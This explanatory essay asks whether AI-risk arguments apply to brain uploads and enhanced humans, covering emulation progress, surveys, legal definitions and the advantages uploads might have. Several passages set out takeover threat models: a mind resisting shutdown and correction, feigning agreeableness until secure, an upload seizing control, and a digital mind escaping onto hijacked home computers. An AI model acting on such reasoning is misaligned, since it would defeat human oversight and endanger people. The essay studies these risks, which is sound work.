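# Do the risks of artificial intelligence also apply to uploaded and enhanced human minds?

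## What are uploads and enhanced humans, and what is the AI risk argument they are tested against?

Uploads and enhanced humans are two hypothetical kinds of mind that would begin as people. An upload would be a working copy of one person's brain, run on a computer. An enhanced human would be a living person with mental abilities well beyond the present human range, achieved through genetic, medical or electronic means. They come up in discussions of artificial intelligence because either might lead to superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field that matters, and the gravest warnings about AI concern superintelligence. Those warnings were developed for systems that engineers design or train without modeling them on a particular brain. It is unclear how much of the reasoning behind these warnings applies to minds that began as people.

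An upload is a model built from a scan of a particular person's brain and run on a computer. For example, a laboratory might scan a bridge engineer's brain after her death and run a model that remembers her bridges and asks about her husband. An enhanced human is a living person whose abilities have been increased, such as an engineer with a brain implant that lets him hold an entire bridge design in mind and check it in seconds. The language model behind a chatbot is instead a mind built from scratch, if it is a mind at all. Its makers start with random numbers and adjust them until the program predicts text well. Chatbots and uploads are both digital minds, meaning minds that run on a computer, and enhanced humans are not. Writers disagree about whether the word "AI" should include uploads. Brain-like AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying a particular person's, falls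 somewhere between chatbots and uploads.

### From a brain to a running program

Whole brain emulation is the technique that would produce an upload. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in the roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how laboratories carry out the early steps on small animals today.

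Uploading starts with a dead brain, because present methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals that hold its structure in place, cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each one under an electron microscope. Interpreting the images is the slow part. Software lines up the sections and follows every branch of every neuron from one section to the next, marking the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. People then correct the software where it has fused two neurons into one or cut a branch off halfway. They also need to work out what type each cell is and which chemical each synapse releases. Finally, modellers give every neuron and synapse a rule for how its state changes over time, connect the whole model to a simulated or robotic body, and run it.

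Sandberg and Bostrom mathematically distinguish an emulation of this sort from a mere simulation. Suppose a brain has a state x(t) at time t, receives an input I, and moves to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Its behaviour is an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model of a brain would probably fail the strict version of this test, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which means that tiny differences at the start grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's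 own noise, so that whatever the model does is something the original might have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with an imagined language model trained on someone's diary. It could write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

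How detailed the copy must be is an open question. In Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, the answer depends on the purpose. Someone who emulates an old computer reproduces what its processor and memory do with stored information and ignores the underlying electronics, though reproducing an analogue video effect might require emulating the electronics too. For brains, Sandberg and Bostrom define three achievements. A brain emulator models the states and workings of a brain in relatively fine detail. A mind emulation is accurate enough to produce the effects of having a mind. A person emulation reproduces one particular mind, and only this would give the dead engineer's husband his wife back, or something like her. The simplest models that Zanichelli and colleagues review treat a neuron as a single point that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Others divide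 each neuron into compartments or track the channels that let charged particles through its membrane, and some researchers suspect that a faithful copy would have to include individual molecules and their shapes.

Engineers could in principle do all this without knowing how a brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom call it an important hypothesis that emulation needs only a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules by which they change. The builders would not need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is.

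### How far emulation has got

By late 2026 nobody had shown a faithful emulation of any animal, even the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl but cannot reproduce the animal's full range of behaviour, including learning. This is partly because a wiring diagram is not enough to work out how the neurons function. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took paths that could not have been predicted from the wiring diagram, because some of them travel outside the synapses.

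Brain mapping has advanced much faster than brain modelling. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which includes the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Press accounts disagree about how many connections the male map contains. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, gives roughly 125 million, while IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* gives more than 300 million. Only tiny pieces of mammal brains have been mapped.

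| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | How much people have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female fruit fly, whole brain | 139,255 | over 50 million | all of it |
| Male fruit fly, central nervous system | over 166,000 | 125 million to over 300 million | all of it |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | about 120,000 | 523 million, counted by software | a small fraction |
| Human, about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | about 16,000 cells | 150 million | 104 cells |
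| Human, whole brain | 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | no complete map exists |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the female fly's, and the mapped human sample is about 0.00007 percent of a brain. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and more tangled than those of larval zebrafish. The images alone would take up more than two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

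Money and storage are tractable problems. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the deeper problem is that the field has no agreed test for whether an emulation has succeeded and does not know which biological details a faithful one needs. The field is also much better at mapping dead brains than at recording living ones. No team has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each neuron and each of its signals. The nearest attempts, at much slower sampling rates, cover about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish brain and about half the neurons of the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues think such a recording will never be possible in humans. Anyone emulating a person would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry, which nobody can yet do, and electron microscope images leave out most of the chemistry. Current models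 also mostly ignore neuromodulators, substances that change how whole circuits respond. Zanichelli and colleagues hope their report will draw new talent to the field, so they have no motive to exaggerate the obstacles.

Computing power is less of a barrier than one might expect. One team whose work the report reviews simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, running between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. But the team inferred the connections from scans made up of three-millimetre cubes, which are far too coarse to show individual neurons. The simulation therefore had about as many neurons as a human brain without copying any particular person's brain.

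In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company claimed that its emulation of over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses was connected to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. The company's video shows a fly walking, cleaning itself and eating. Millions of people saw the announcement.

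The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, which appeared within weeks, criticises the demonstration in detail. Eon had joined two things that other scientists had already made: a simplified model of the fly's brain and a simulated fly body that could already walk and groom. When the virtual fly touched sugar, the program activated the matching sensory neurons and ran the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then read the activity of a small, hand-picked set of output neurons and turned it into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom", which the body's own controllers carried out. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon had modelled none of them. The decisive objection is that a short script (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video, so the fly-like behaviour on screen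 is no evidence that the brain model works. Eon conceded much of this in its own technical write-up, which described the activity in the visual system as somewhat decorative and said that structure alone had not been proved sufficient to recover everything a fly does.

The brain model underneath is more credible than the announcement. Philip Shiu and colleagues built it from the female fly's wiring and published it in 2024. It has a single adjustable number, the overall strength of a synapse, and 91 percent of its 164 predictions about feeding and grooming matched experiments. These figures come from the 2025 report, which Shiu co-wrote, but the predictions were tested on real flies and could have failed. The tests show that wiring carries a good deal of information about function, at least in fairly short circuits that lead from a taste or a touch to a movement, but they are far from showing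 that the model reproduces a whole fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the model takes only the layout and number of contacts from the map. Everything else is either predicted by another model or set to one value for every neuron in the brain.

Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, answered that uploading comes in degrees. The essay counters that any model with some real wiring would then count as a partial upload, including the one Eon started from, and the word would no longer distinguish uploads from other models. Carboncopies, a foundation that works on brain emulation, responded to the episode by calling for careful definitions and agreed measures of success. Zanichelli and colleagues had complained six months earlier that these were lacking.

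In the comments under the essay, one reader argues that crude emulations may do better than the critics expect, because artificial neural networks keep working when engineers delete connections or add noise, and brains evolved to run in noisy conditions. Another replies that random errors tend to cancel out but systematic errors do not. That reader estimates that about a microgram of LSD in the brain is enough to change a person's mental state dramatically, so a model that left out one signalling pathway might behave well until the pathway mattered. Nobody has the data to settle this, and the obvious way to get it would be to emulate animals.

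Later in the year hobbyists used the male fly's map to play the video game Doom. The same caution applies here, because the programmers chose which cells would control moving and shooting, as IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* points out. In November The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. There are already doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Under the 2025 report's definitions, a model that learns to match recordings is a simulation unless it also reproduces the brain processes that produced them.

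### Which kind of digital mind experts expect first

If emulation is this far off, minds built from scratch may well arrive long before uploads. The best available survey suggests the same, though its question was slightly different. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people forecasting questions in February and March 2025. Eighteen of them did research on digital minds, 18 worked on AI or AI policy, seven were professional forecasters, and 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, so a program more intelligent than any human would not count if it felt nothing.

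The respondents thought brain simulations were more likely than machine learning systems to be capable of having experiences in principle, with median probabilities of 88 and 70 percent. But they thought the first digital mind was more likely to be a machine learning system (a median of 50 percent) than a brain simulation (15 percent) or some other design (10 percent). The median probability that there would never be one was 20 percent. Several gave reasons for favouring machine learning, including the funding it receives and brain emulation's poor record. One cited the European Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and fell short of many of its aims. AI might also speed up work on emulation, but in that case AI would have come first.

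Survey respondents also estimated the chance that any digital mind would come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that does nearly every kind of paid work at least as well as people do. The median estimate was 27.5 percent. One argument is that emulation could arrive before AGI only if governments or companies agreed to halt the machine learning route.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. That may inflate the overall chances, but there is less reason to think it would change the order. The definition of a digital mind matters more when the question is which minds will be powerful, because it counts only systems that can feel. A respondent who doubted that chatbots could ever feel might name brain simulation as the most likely first digital mind, while also expecting unfeeling machines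 to surpass humanity decades earlier. The 15 percent figure therefore probably overstates the chance that a powerful upload will exist before a powerful AI does.

### The argument about AI

The case for thinking advanced AI dangerous comes in many versions. Most of them need four claims.

1. The mind gains a large advantage in ability over humanity.
2. Its goals may differ from ours.
3. Most goals give it reason to seek power and to resist correction.
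4. We may be unable to correct it in time.

If all four claims are true of some mind, the result could be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The claims don't mention silicon or training data, so we can ask whether they are true of the engineer's upload or her colleague, just as we can for a chatbot's successors.

The advantage in the opening claim might come from speed, numbers or better thinking. It could grow dramatically through an intelligence explosion, in which a mind improves its own abilities and the improved mind makes further improvements faster. A lead that built up over years would also be enough for the argument, provided it grew so large that people could no longer win a contest against the mind.

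*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that intelligence and final goals are independent, so that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, and it answers the old and natural objection that a superintelligence would also be wise and would see no point in harming anyone. By a final goal he means something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. That skill can serve any goal, so a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

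The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom does not rely on that view. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a very intelligent agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, might never come to hold those beliefs, or might have a make-up so alien that nothing in it corresponded to belief and desire. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Even if we call the man irrational, he could still be an excellent planner who schedules his painful operations for Tuesdays.

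Someone who believes in objective moral truths can object that a mind that failed to grasp them would not be fully rational. Bostrom can accept this, because safety depends on what the mind is able to do, and a brilliant planner with no moral understanding is dangerous whether or not we call it rational. The thesis is also only about what is possible, not how likely bad goals are, which both its critics and its supporters sometimes miss. On likelihood, Bostrom relies on a separate claim that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with anything like human values.

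Human origins might make a difference here. Bostrom pictures all human minds as a small cluster in the space of possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. An upload would start inside that cluster. He thinks it might inherit the motives of the person it came from and keep some of them even after enhancement made it superintelligent, but that the uploading process or later changes could easily corrupt them. This is a question of alignment, the match between what a powerful mind aims at and what the people affected by it would want it to aim at.

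The claim about power rests on Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because some things are useful for nearly any purpose. A system whose only goal is to calculate further digits of pi has a reason to stay on, even though it places no value on its own existence, because it can't calculate digits once it is switched off. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because its future self would do something else if someone gave it a new one. And it has a reason to gather more computers, and more influence over the people who allocate them, because both would help it calculate more digits. The same reasons apply to a system whose goal is to cure every disease. People will find it hard to correct a system that stays on, keeps its goals and gathers resources, even if it isn't hostile.

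Bostrom states this as a tendency, and it has exceptions. The reasoning about survival applies to goals that extend some way into the future, so a system that cared only about the next minute would have little reason to protect itself. An agent might also change its final goals deliberately. It might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it. It might want to become more compassionate, or delete part of a goal that took more storage than it was likely to be worth. Bostrom also observes that people often seem content to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those values are. A person usually treats survival as an end, but a software agent that can copy itself exactly may care little about any one copy as long as other copies keep its goals. An upload would have a human's attachments and a program's ability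 to copy itself, and it is hard to say in advance which would govern its behaviour.

The last claim is that people may not catch a mind with bad goals and good reasons to seek power early enough to keep the problem manageable. They would have to notice the fault, agree about it and act while they still could, and a mind that foresaw this would have reason to seem agreeable until it was secure. Much then depends on whether anyone can read the mind's goals directly, and human origin would not guarantee that they can. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that emulation requires knowing only a brain's parts and their local rules, builders could run an upload without understanding how it thinks any better than they understood how the living brain did.

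## Does the term "artificial intelligence" cover a mind that was copied or improved?

Writers use "artificial intelligence" in two ways, and the uploaded bridge engineer counts as AI in only one of them. In the narrow sense, AI means a mind built from scratch, and an upload is a different thing that might arrive before or after AI. In the broad sense, AI means any sufficiently capable mind that people produce by technical means, including by copying a brain. Both uses are reasonable, but a reader who doesn't notice the difference may think uploads are safe or dangerous just because of whether an author included them in a discussion of AI.

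### The narrow use and the broad use

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts the ways an existential catastrophe might happen. In one entry, he supposes that uploads come "before human-level artificial intelligence". This order is possible only if an upload doesn't count as human-level AI, since a faithful copy of an adult would think about as well as the adult did. In this scenario, one upload makes itself superhuman and takes control. Bostrom lists this separately from a takeover by a badly programmed superintelligence. The distinction makes sense because the badly programmed system would get its goals from a programmer's mistake, while the upload would act on the preferences of the person it came from, who might be an egoist.

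*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) uses the term "artificial intelligence" broadly. Eth describes three main pathways to AI that is at least as smart as people in most or all respects: building a mind from scratch, building brain-like AI, and whole brain emulation. Eth counts all three as artificial general intelligence and compares how safe they would be. Eth also places the simulation of a generic human brain, one not copied from any particular person, between brain-like AI and an upload.

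Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the intelligence explosion, defines "AI" in the broad sense. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. One of his arguments that AI will come is that the brain is a machine, we will eventually be able to emulate it, and "if we emulate this machine, there will be AI". He concludes that AI will arrive unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

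Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on whether the copy understands or experiences anything, because he stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone. He does think that a copy of the brain's internal computations would have both understanding and experience.

Chalmers uses "AI" differently from everyday usage. A spam filter is not AI in his sense, because it falls far short of an average human. An upload of the engineer is AI but not AI+, since emulating her brain more accurately makes the copy closer to the original without making it more intelligent. Running the upload a thousand times faster would not make it AI+ either, because Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate.

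He finds enhanced humans harder to classify, and writes that it is not obvious whether they should count as AI. He stipulates that the baseline for human intelligence stays at present standards and that a mind with nonbiological parts counts as artificial. The engineer's colleague would therefore become AI+ if his implant made him more intelligent than anyone alive today. So might a person whose thinking relied on very capable devices outside the skull. The stipulation doesn't settle the case of a genetically enhanced person of equal ability, who has no nonbiological parts. He adopts this usage for the convenience of one argument, and it is far from ordinary speech, in which nobody would say that surgery had turned the colleague into an AI.

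When Chalmers discusses what these minds would value, he returns to the narrow distinction but uses new names. "Human-based AI" covers emulations and extended humans, and "non-human-based AI" covers the rest. He needs both the broad and narrow terms because a mind's origin matters little to whether it could gain a large advantage over humanity, but could matter a great deal to whether its goals would differ from ours.

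### Four things the word could be tracking

People could be using at least four criteria when they call something AI: that people made it, that it runs on a machine, that someone designed or trained its workings, and that it was never a particular person. A large language model meets all four, so nobody has had to choose between them, but other cases meet only some of them.

| Case | People made it | Runs on a machine | Someone designed or trained its workings | No human past |
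|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Upload | the copy, but not the pattern | yes | no | no |
| Upload that has rewritten itself | in part | yes | more with each change | no |
| Person with a brain implant | only the implant | only the implant | only the implant | no |
| Genetically enhanced person | only some genetic changes | no | no | no |

The most natural reading of "artificial" is "made by people", but that definition has to exclude children, since parents make them. Chalmers calls biological reproduction the current standard method of creating human-level intelligence. Even with children excluded, an upload is hard to classify. Technicians would make the running program but would not have designed the engineer's mind, much as a photographer makes a picture without designing the face in it.

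Asking whether the mind runs on a machine gives clearer answers, provided that "machine" means something manufactured. Chalmers uses the word for any system of parts that interact according to laws, which includes every living brain. Gradual changes are harder to classify. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes "exocortices", hypothetical implants that would take over the work of a person's cortex little by little. Someone with such an implant might become a mind running mostly on hardware without ever having an operation that could properly be called uploading.

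Whether a mind was designed or trained best explains the narrow use of the term. This criterion includes a language model and excludes a fresh upload, and it fits Bostrom's separate entry for bad programming. But if the engineer's upload redesigns her memory, then her planning, then whatever makes her tire of a problem, an earlier version of her will eventually have designed most of her workings. She could then count as AI, though no single edit would have made her so.

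By contrast, however much she changed, it would still be true that she had once been a woman who built bridges. A writer who classified her by her human past would go on calling her an upload even after nothing of the woman was left, though her goals by then might have little to do with that past.

People who use the term broadly and people who use it narrowly can therefore agree on every fact about an upload but disagree about which of those facts the term should describe.

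### What the legal definitions would catch

Laws can't leave the choice open in the same way, because legal duties depend on the definition. No uploaded mind exists, so no court or regulator has had to decide whether one is an AI system, and any answer is an interpretation of the law's wording.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The system's origin doesn't matter under this definition. On a plain reading, the definition covers the engineer's upload, since she would run on a computer, look at a drawing and decide what was wrong with it. It also covers the upload that has rewritten itself. The software in her colleague's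 implant could be an AI system too, with the colleague as its user. The genetically enhanced person is not covered, because she is not machine-based.

Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, uses nearly the same words and adds that the system's design must allow it some autonomy. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each part of the definition. Some of these explanations suggest that an upload would count as an AI system, and others suggest that it would not.

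Much of the guidance favours including uploads. AI systems are "developed with and run on machines", as an upload would be. A system has enough autonomy if it can produce an output that no human controls by hand or specifies exactly. Its objectives may be implicit and may arise from its interaction with its environment. It does not need to be able to keep learning. An upload would meet these conditions as easily as a chatbot does.

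The difficulty is the word "infers". The Commission takes inferring how to generate outputs to refer to the building phase, when developers use AI techniques to give the system this ability. It recognises two kinds of technique: machine learning, in which a system learns from data how to achieve certain objectives, and approaches that reason from knowledge and rules that experts have encoded. Copying a brain is neither. Technicians would probably use machine learning to trace neurons in the images, but that software would learn only to trace neurons. The upload's knowledge of bridges would come from what the engineer learned at university, decades before anyone scanned her.

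A laboratory's lawyer could go further and argue that an emulation only carries out rules that modellers wrote for each neuron, so it would count as one of the traditional programs the Act excludes. A regulator's lawyer could answer that the modellers wrote only the local rules, and that nobody wrote the engineer's judgement about a cracked girder. The Article's wording seems to favour the regulator, but the Commission's explanation of "infers" seems to favour the laboratory. The laboratory's case would be weaker if the upload had since rebuilt herself with machine learning. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

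Another passage extends "machine-based" to biological or organic systems, provided that they supply computational capacity. *A closer look at the EU AI Act*, a commentary from the IT consultancy Conclusion, calls this far-reaching on the grounds that brains are to a large extent computers too, and says it will be hard to draw the line once a device connects a brain to an AI system. The worry seems misplaced for genetically enhanced people. The guidelines still require that developers build the system with machines, and the Act regulates products that companies develop, sell and put into use. The passage more plausibly refers to living tissue used as computing hardware. The worry is fair for a person whose implant did most of their thinking, because it would be hard to separate the product from its user.

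California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, starts with a broad definition and then narrows sharply. The text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that can infer how to generate outputs. The "or" means that an engineered system need not be a machine. Someone reading the phrase literally could try to argue that it covers a genetically engineered person, though it is hard to imagine a court agreeing.

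This matters little, because the main duties apply only to developers of frontier models. A frontier model must first be a foundation model, "trained on a broad data set" and adaptable to many tasks, and its training must have used more than 10^26 computing operations. A language model can meet these conditions. An upload would be adaptable to many tasks, but nobody would have trained her in the statute's ordinary sense. She might well exceed 10^26 operations just by running. Sotala cites an estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom that a real-time upload would most likely need between 10^18 and 10^25 operations per second, so she would pass 10^26 after a little over three years at the low end and after ten seconds at the high end. But the statute counts only computing used for training and later modification. Running a finished mind would be neither, unless a court decided that an upload who learned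 on the job was still in training.

The same statute's wording reflects an assumption that the model is not human. Its list of catastrophic risks includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". That comparison is straightforward for a language model, but before applying it to the engineer's upload, the drafters would have to say whether the upload counts as a human.

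The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 has no legal force, but it goes furthest in the other direction. Its one operative sentence, quoted in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The sentence doesn't contain the word "AI". Taken literally, it would cover a rewritten upload or an enhanced human that became superintelligent, but not an ordinary upload.

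Probably few signatories meant this. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the statement, counted almost 65,000 of them. One, writing in Asia Times, described superintelligence as AI systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as AI vastly more capable than humans. People who ask how governments should respond to superintelligence often use the term "artificial superintelligence" instead, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. A treaty that used this term would cover a superintelligent upload only if its definition of AI did, so its negotiators would have to return to the four criteria.

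### Other words for the whole group

A different term might avoid the problem. Of the several in use, "digital mind" is the most useful for comparing uploads with chatbots. Sotala uses it to warn, without singling out either, that people might create minds whose goals are very different from humanity's and which, as a group, end up with more power to achieve them. But the term leaves out the genetically enhanced person and fits the colleague with the implant badly. Some writers also use it more strictly, as Caviola and Saad did when they counted only systems that can feel.

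"Machine intelligence" fits an upload better than "artificial intelligence" does because it doesn't suggest that somebody designed the mind. The statistician I. J. Good used a similar term in 1965, "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. But "machine intelligence" leaves out biological enhancement, and some people would object to using it even for uploads, because they think the intelligence belongs to the person who was uploaded and the machine only runs it.

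"Superintelligence" can cover all the routes, unless an author defines it as a kind of AI, as Chalmers does. But it excludes everything below a very high threshold. An upload with an ordinary mind that runs a thousand times faster is not superintelligent in Chalmers's sense. Neither is any single member of a large group of ordinary uploads, although Sotala's description of the danger applies to groups. A rule that mentioned only superintelligence could miss both cases.

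### Whether the narrow term does harm

The objection to the narrow term is that it lets people overlook other powerful minds. Eth observed in 2017 that most research on aligning artificial general intelligence with human values assumed a system programmed from the ground up, although each route to such intelligence poses different problems. The law could have the same gap. On the reading above, California's SB 53 would not require a company that ran uploads to produce a safety framework, even if one of the uploads had made herself more capable than any language model.

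It is hard to tell how much the choice of term contributes to this. Researchers study what is available to them, such as language models, and no uploads exist. Eth uses the broad term and still found that the research concentrated on minds built from scratch.

The narrow term is also useful because it marks a difference in origin that even Chalmers had to reintroduce when he discussed values, and because it gives legislators something they can measure. When California's Department of Technology reviews parts of SB 53 each year from 2027, it must consider whether developers can tell before training begins that the rules will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. A count of training operations meets both criteria reasonably well. Uploads have no comparable measure. There is no agreed test of a successful emulation, so a legislature that wanted to regulate uploads now would have to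 invent one.

California's legislators also had reasons to keep the law narrow. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill became law, amendments removed models below the computing threshold from the bill and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' objections. A bill that also covered hypothetical minds would have been easier for those opponents to attack.

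A legal definition of AI broad enough to include uploads could itself cause harm. The EU's rules assume that an AI system has a provider who decides its intended purpose. The engineer's upload would already have purposes of her own, and classing her as a provider's product would prejudge what rights she had.

The narrow term seems the better choice for laws about systems that companies are building today. The term becomes harmful when someone concludes that the arguments about AI risk don't apply to an upload because it is not AI. Those arguments depend on what a mind can do and what it wants. Legislators would also have to remember to revisit the wording if uploads came closer. California's yearly review covers the definition of a frontier model and two definitions of its developers, but not the definition of a foundation model, which contains the requirement of training on a broad data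 set.

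## Could an upload gain the same advantages over humanity as an AI?

An upload would have some of an AI's advantages over humanity immediately, but it would gain others only if someone changed how it thinks. Sotala sorts the possible advantages of digital minds into four groups: better hardware, self-improvement, cooperation, and freedom from the weaknesses of human reasoning. The table applies these groups to a new upload of the bridge engineer and to copies of her.

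| Advantage | When an upload would have it | Compared with a mind built from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | at once, on fast enough hardware | probably needs far more computing power |
| Holding more in mind | after modification | harder to add |
| Better algorithms, new mental abilities | after modification | harder to add |
| Freedom from fatigue and boredom | at once, by restarting a rested copy | an AI may never have had either |
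| Copying | at once | fewer copies on the same hardware |
| Cooperation among copies | partly at once | less reliable, because people care about themselves |
| Passing on a single skill | after modification | harder, unless the whole person is copied |
| Freedom from human bias | after modification | an AI may start with fewer biases |

### Running a mind faster

If a computer ran the engineer's emulation at twice the speed of her brain, she would have two seconds of thought for every second that passed outside, without any change to her mind. Even a mind only 10 percent faster than its rivals would gain more than a month of thinking time on them every year.

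An emulation's achievable speed depends partly on how well its work divides among processors. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, n processors run it faster than one processor by a factor of at most 1/((1 − f) + f/n). When f is 99 percent, even unlimited processors give a factor of only 100, which would barely help because a brain model would run so slowly on a single processor. Brains are massively parallel, so an emulation should do much better than this. But once engineers have divided the work as finely as they can, more processors won't make the emulation any faster, though they could run a second copy of it.

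An upload would also take a lot of computing power to run. It has to reproduce everything relevant that a brain does, while the makers of a mind built from scratch can use any method that works. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an upload would likely need 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second. Sotala cites estimates of 10^11 and 10^14 for a mind built from scratch. Those are guesses from the 1990s, but if the higher one is right, the hardware for an upload at the low end of Sandberg and Bostrom's range could run 10,000 such minds.

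Hardware might still be plentiful when the first upload arrives. Sotala describes a "hardware overhang", in which computers powerful enough for digital minds exist long before the software does. Emulation seems prone to this because it is limited more by our knowledge of neurons than by computing power. If the missing knowledge came late, a company with a large data centre might run the first upload at high speed almost immediately. But if an upload needed 10^25 operations per second, there would probably be no spare computing power.

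Sotala suggests that extra parallel computing could act like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow several trains of thought at once. But a faithful emulation of the engineer would reproduce her limits, so more hardware alone would not let her hold more in mind. Someone would also have to enlarge the emulation's circuits and get the new parts to work with the old ones.

### One engineer, a thousand times over

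Raising a child in the United States costs more than $200,000 over 18 years, and the child may need another decade of training before doing skilled work. A copy of an uploaded engineer could start work as soon as a computer was available to run her.

Sotala estimates that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on stolen machines. He assumes that it could hijack as many home computers as the best criminals of 2012, that each computer was a hundred times as powerful as in that year, and that a mind needed 10^13 operations per second. Using the lowest of Sandberg and Bostrom's likely figures for the computing power an upload needs, the same machines would run a single upload at about an eighth of normal speed. Home computers may have become more powerful than Sotala assumed, but an upload would still need at least 100,000 times as much hardware as he allowed for each mind. An upload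 would therefore find it harder than an efficient AI to escape onto stolen hardware, and would depend more on large data centres whose owners could switch it off.

An upload might be able to acquire hardware legally more easily than an AI could. Sotala points out that the law might treat an upload as the same person as before, in which case the engineer could spend her savings on computers. An AI would have to work through its owner or set up a front company.

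Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of her at 100 times human speed for one calendar year. Together the copies do 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 person-years of thinking, but each lives through only 100 years. The company can use all 100,000 person-years on a job that divides easily, such as checking thousands of bridge designs. When each step depends on the one before, as in developing a new theory of how metal fails, there are only 100 years in which to work through the steps, though the other copies may be able to help along the way.

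Physical experiments would still run at ordinary speed. If a girder has to bear a load for six months, the company can run only two such tests in a row that year, and the copies will feel that they have waited 50 years for each result. Suppose ordinary engineers would need ten years to develop a new alloy, eight of them spent thinking and two waiting for tests. At 100 times human speed, the thinking takes about a month, but the tests still take two years, so the whole project goes a little less than five times as fast. The copies could finish sooner by running tests side by side, if they had the laboratories, or by simulating some of them.

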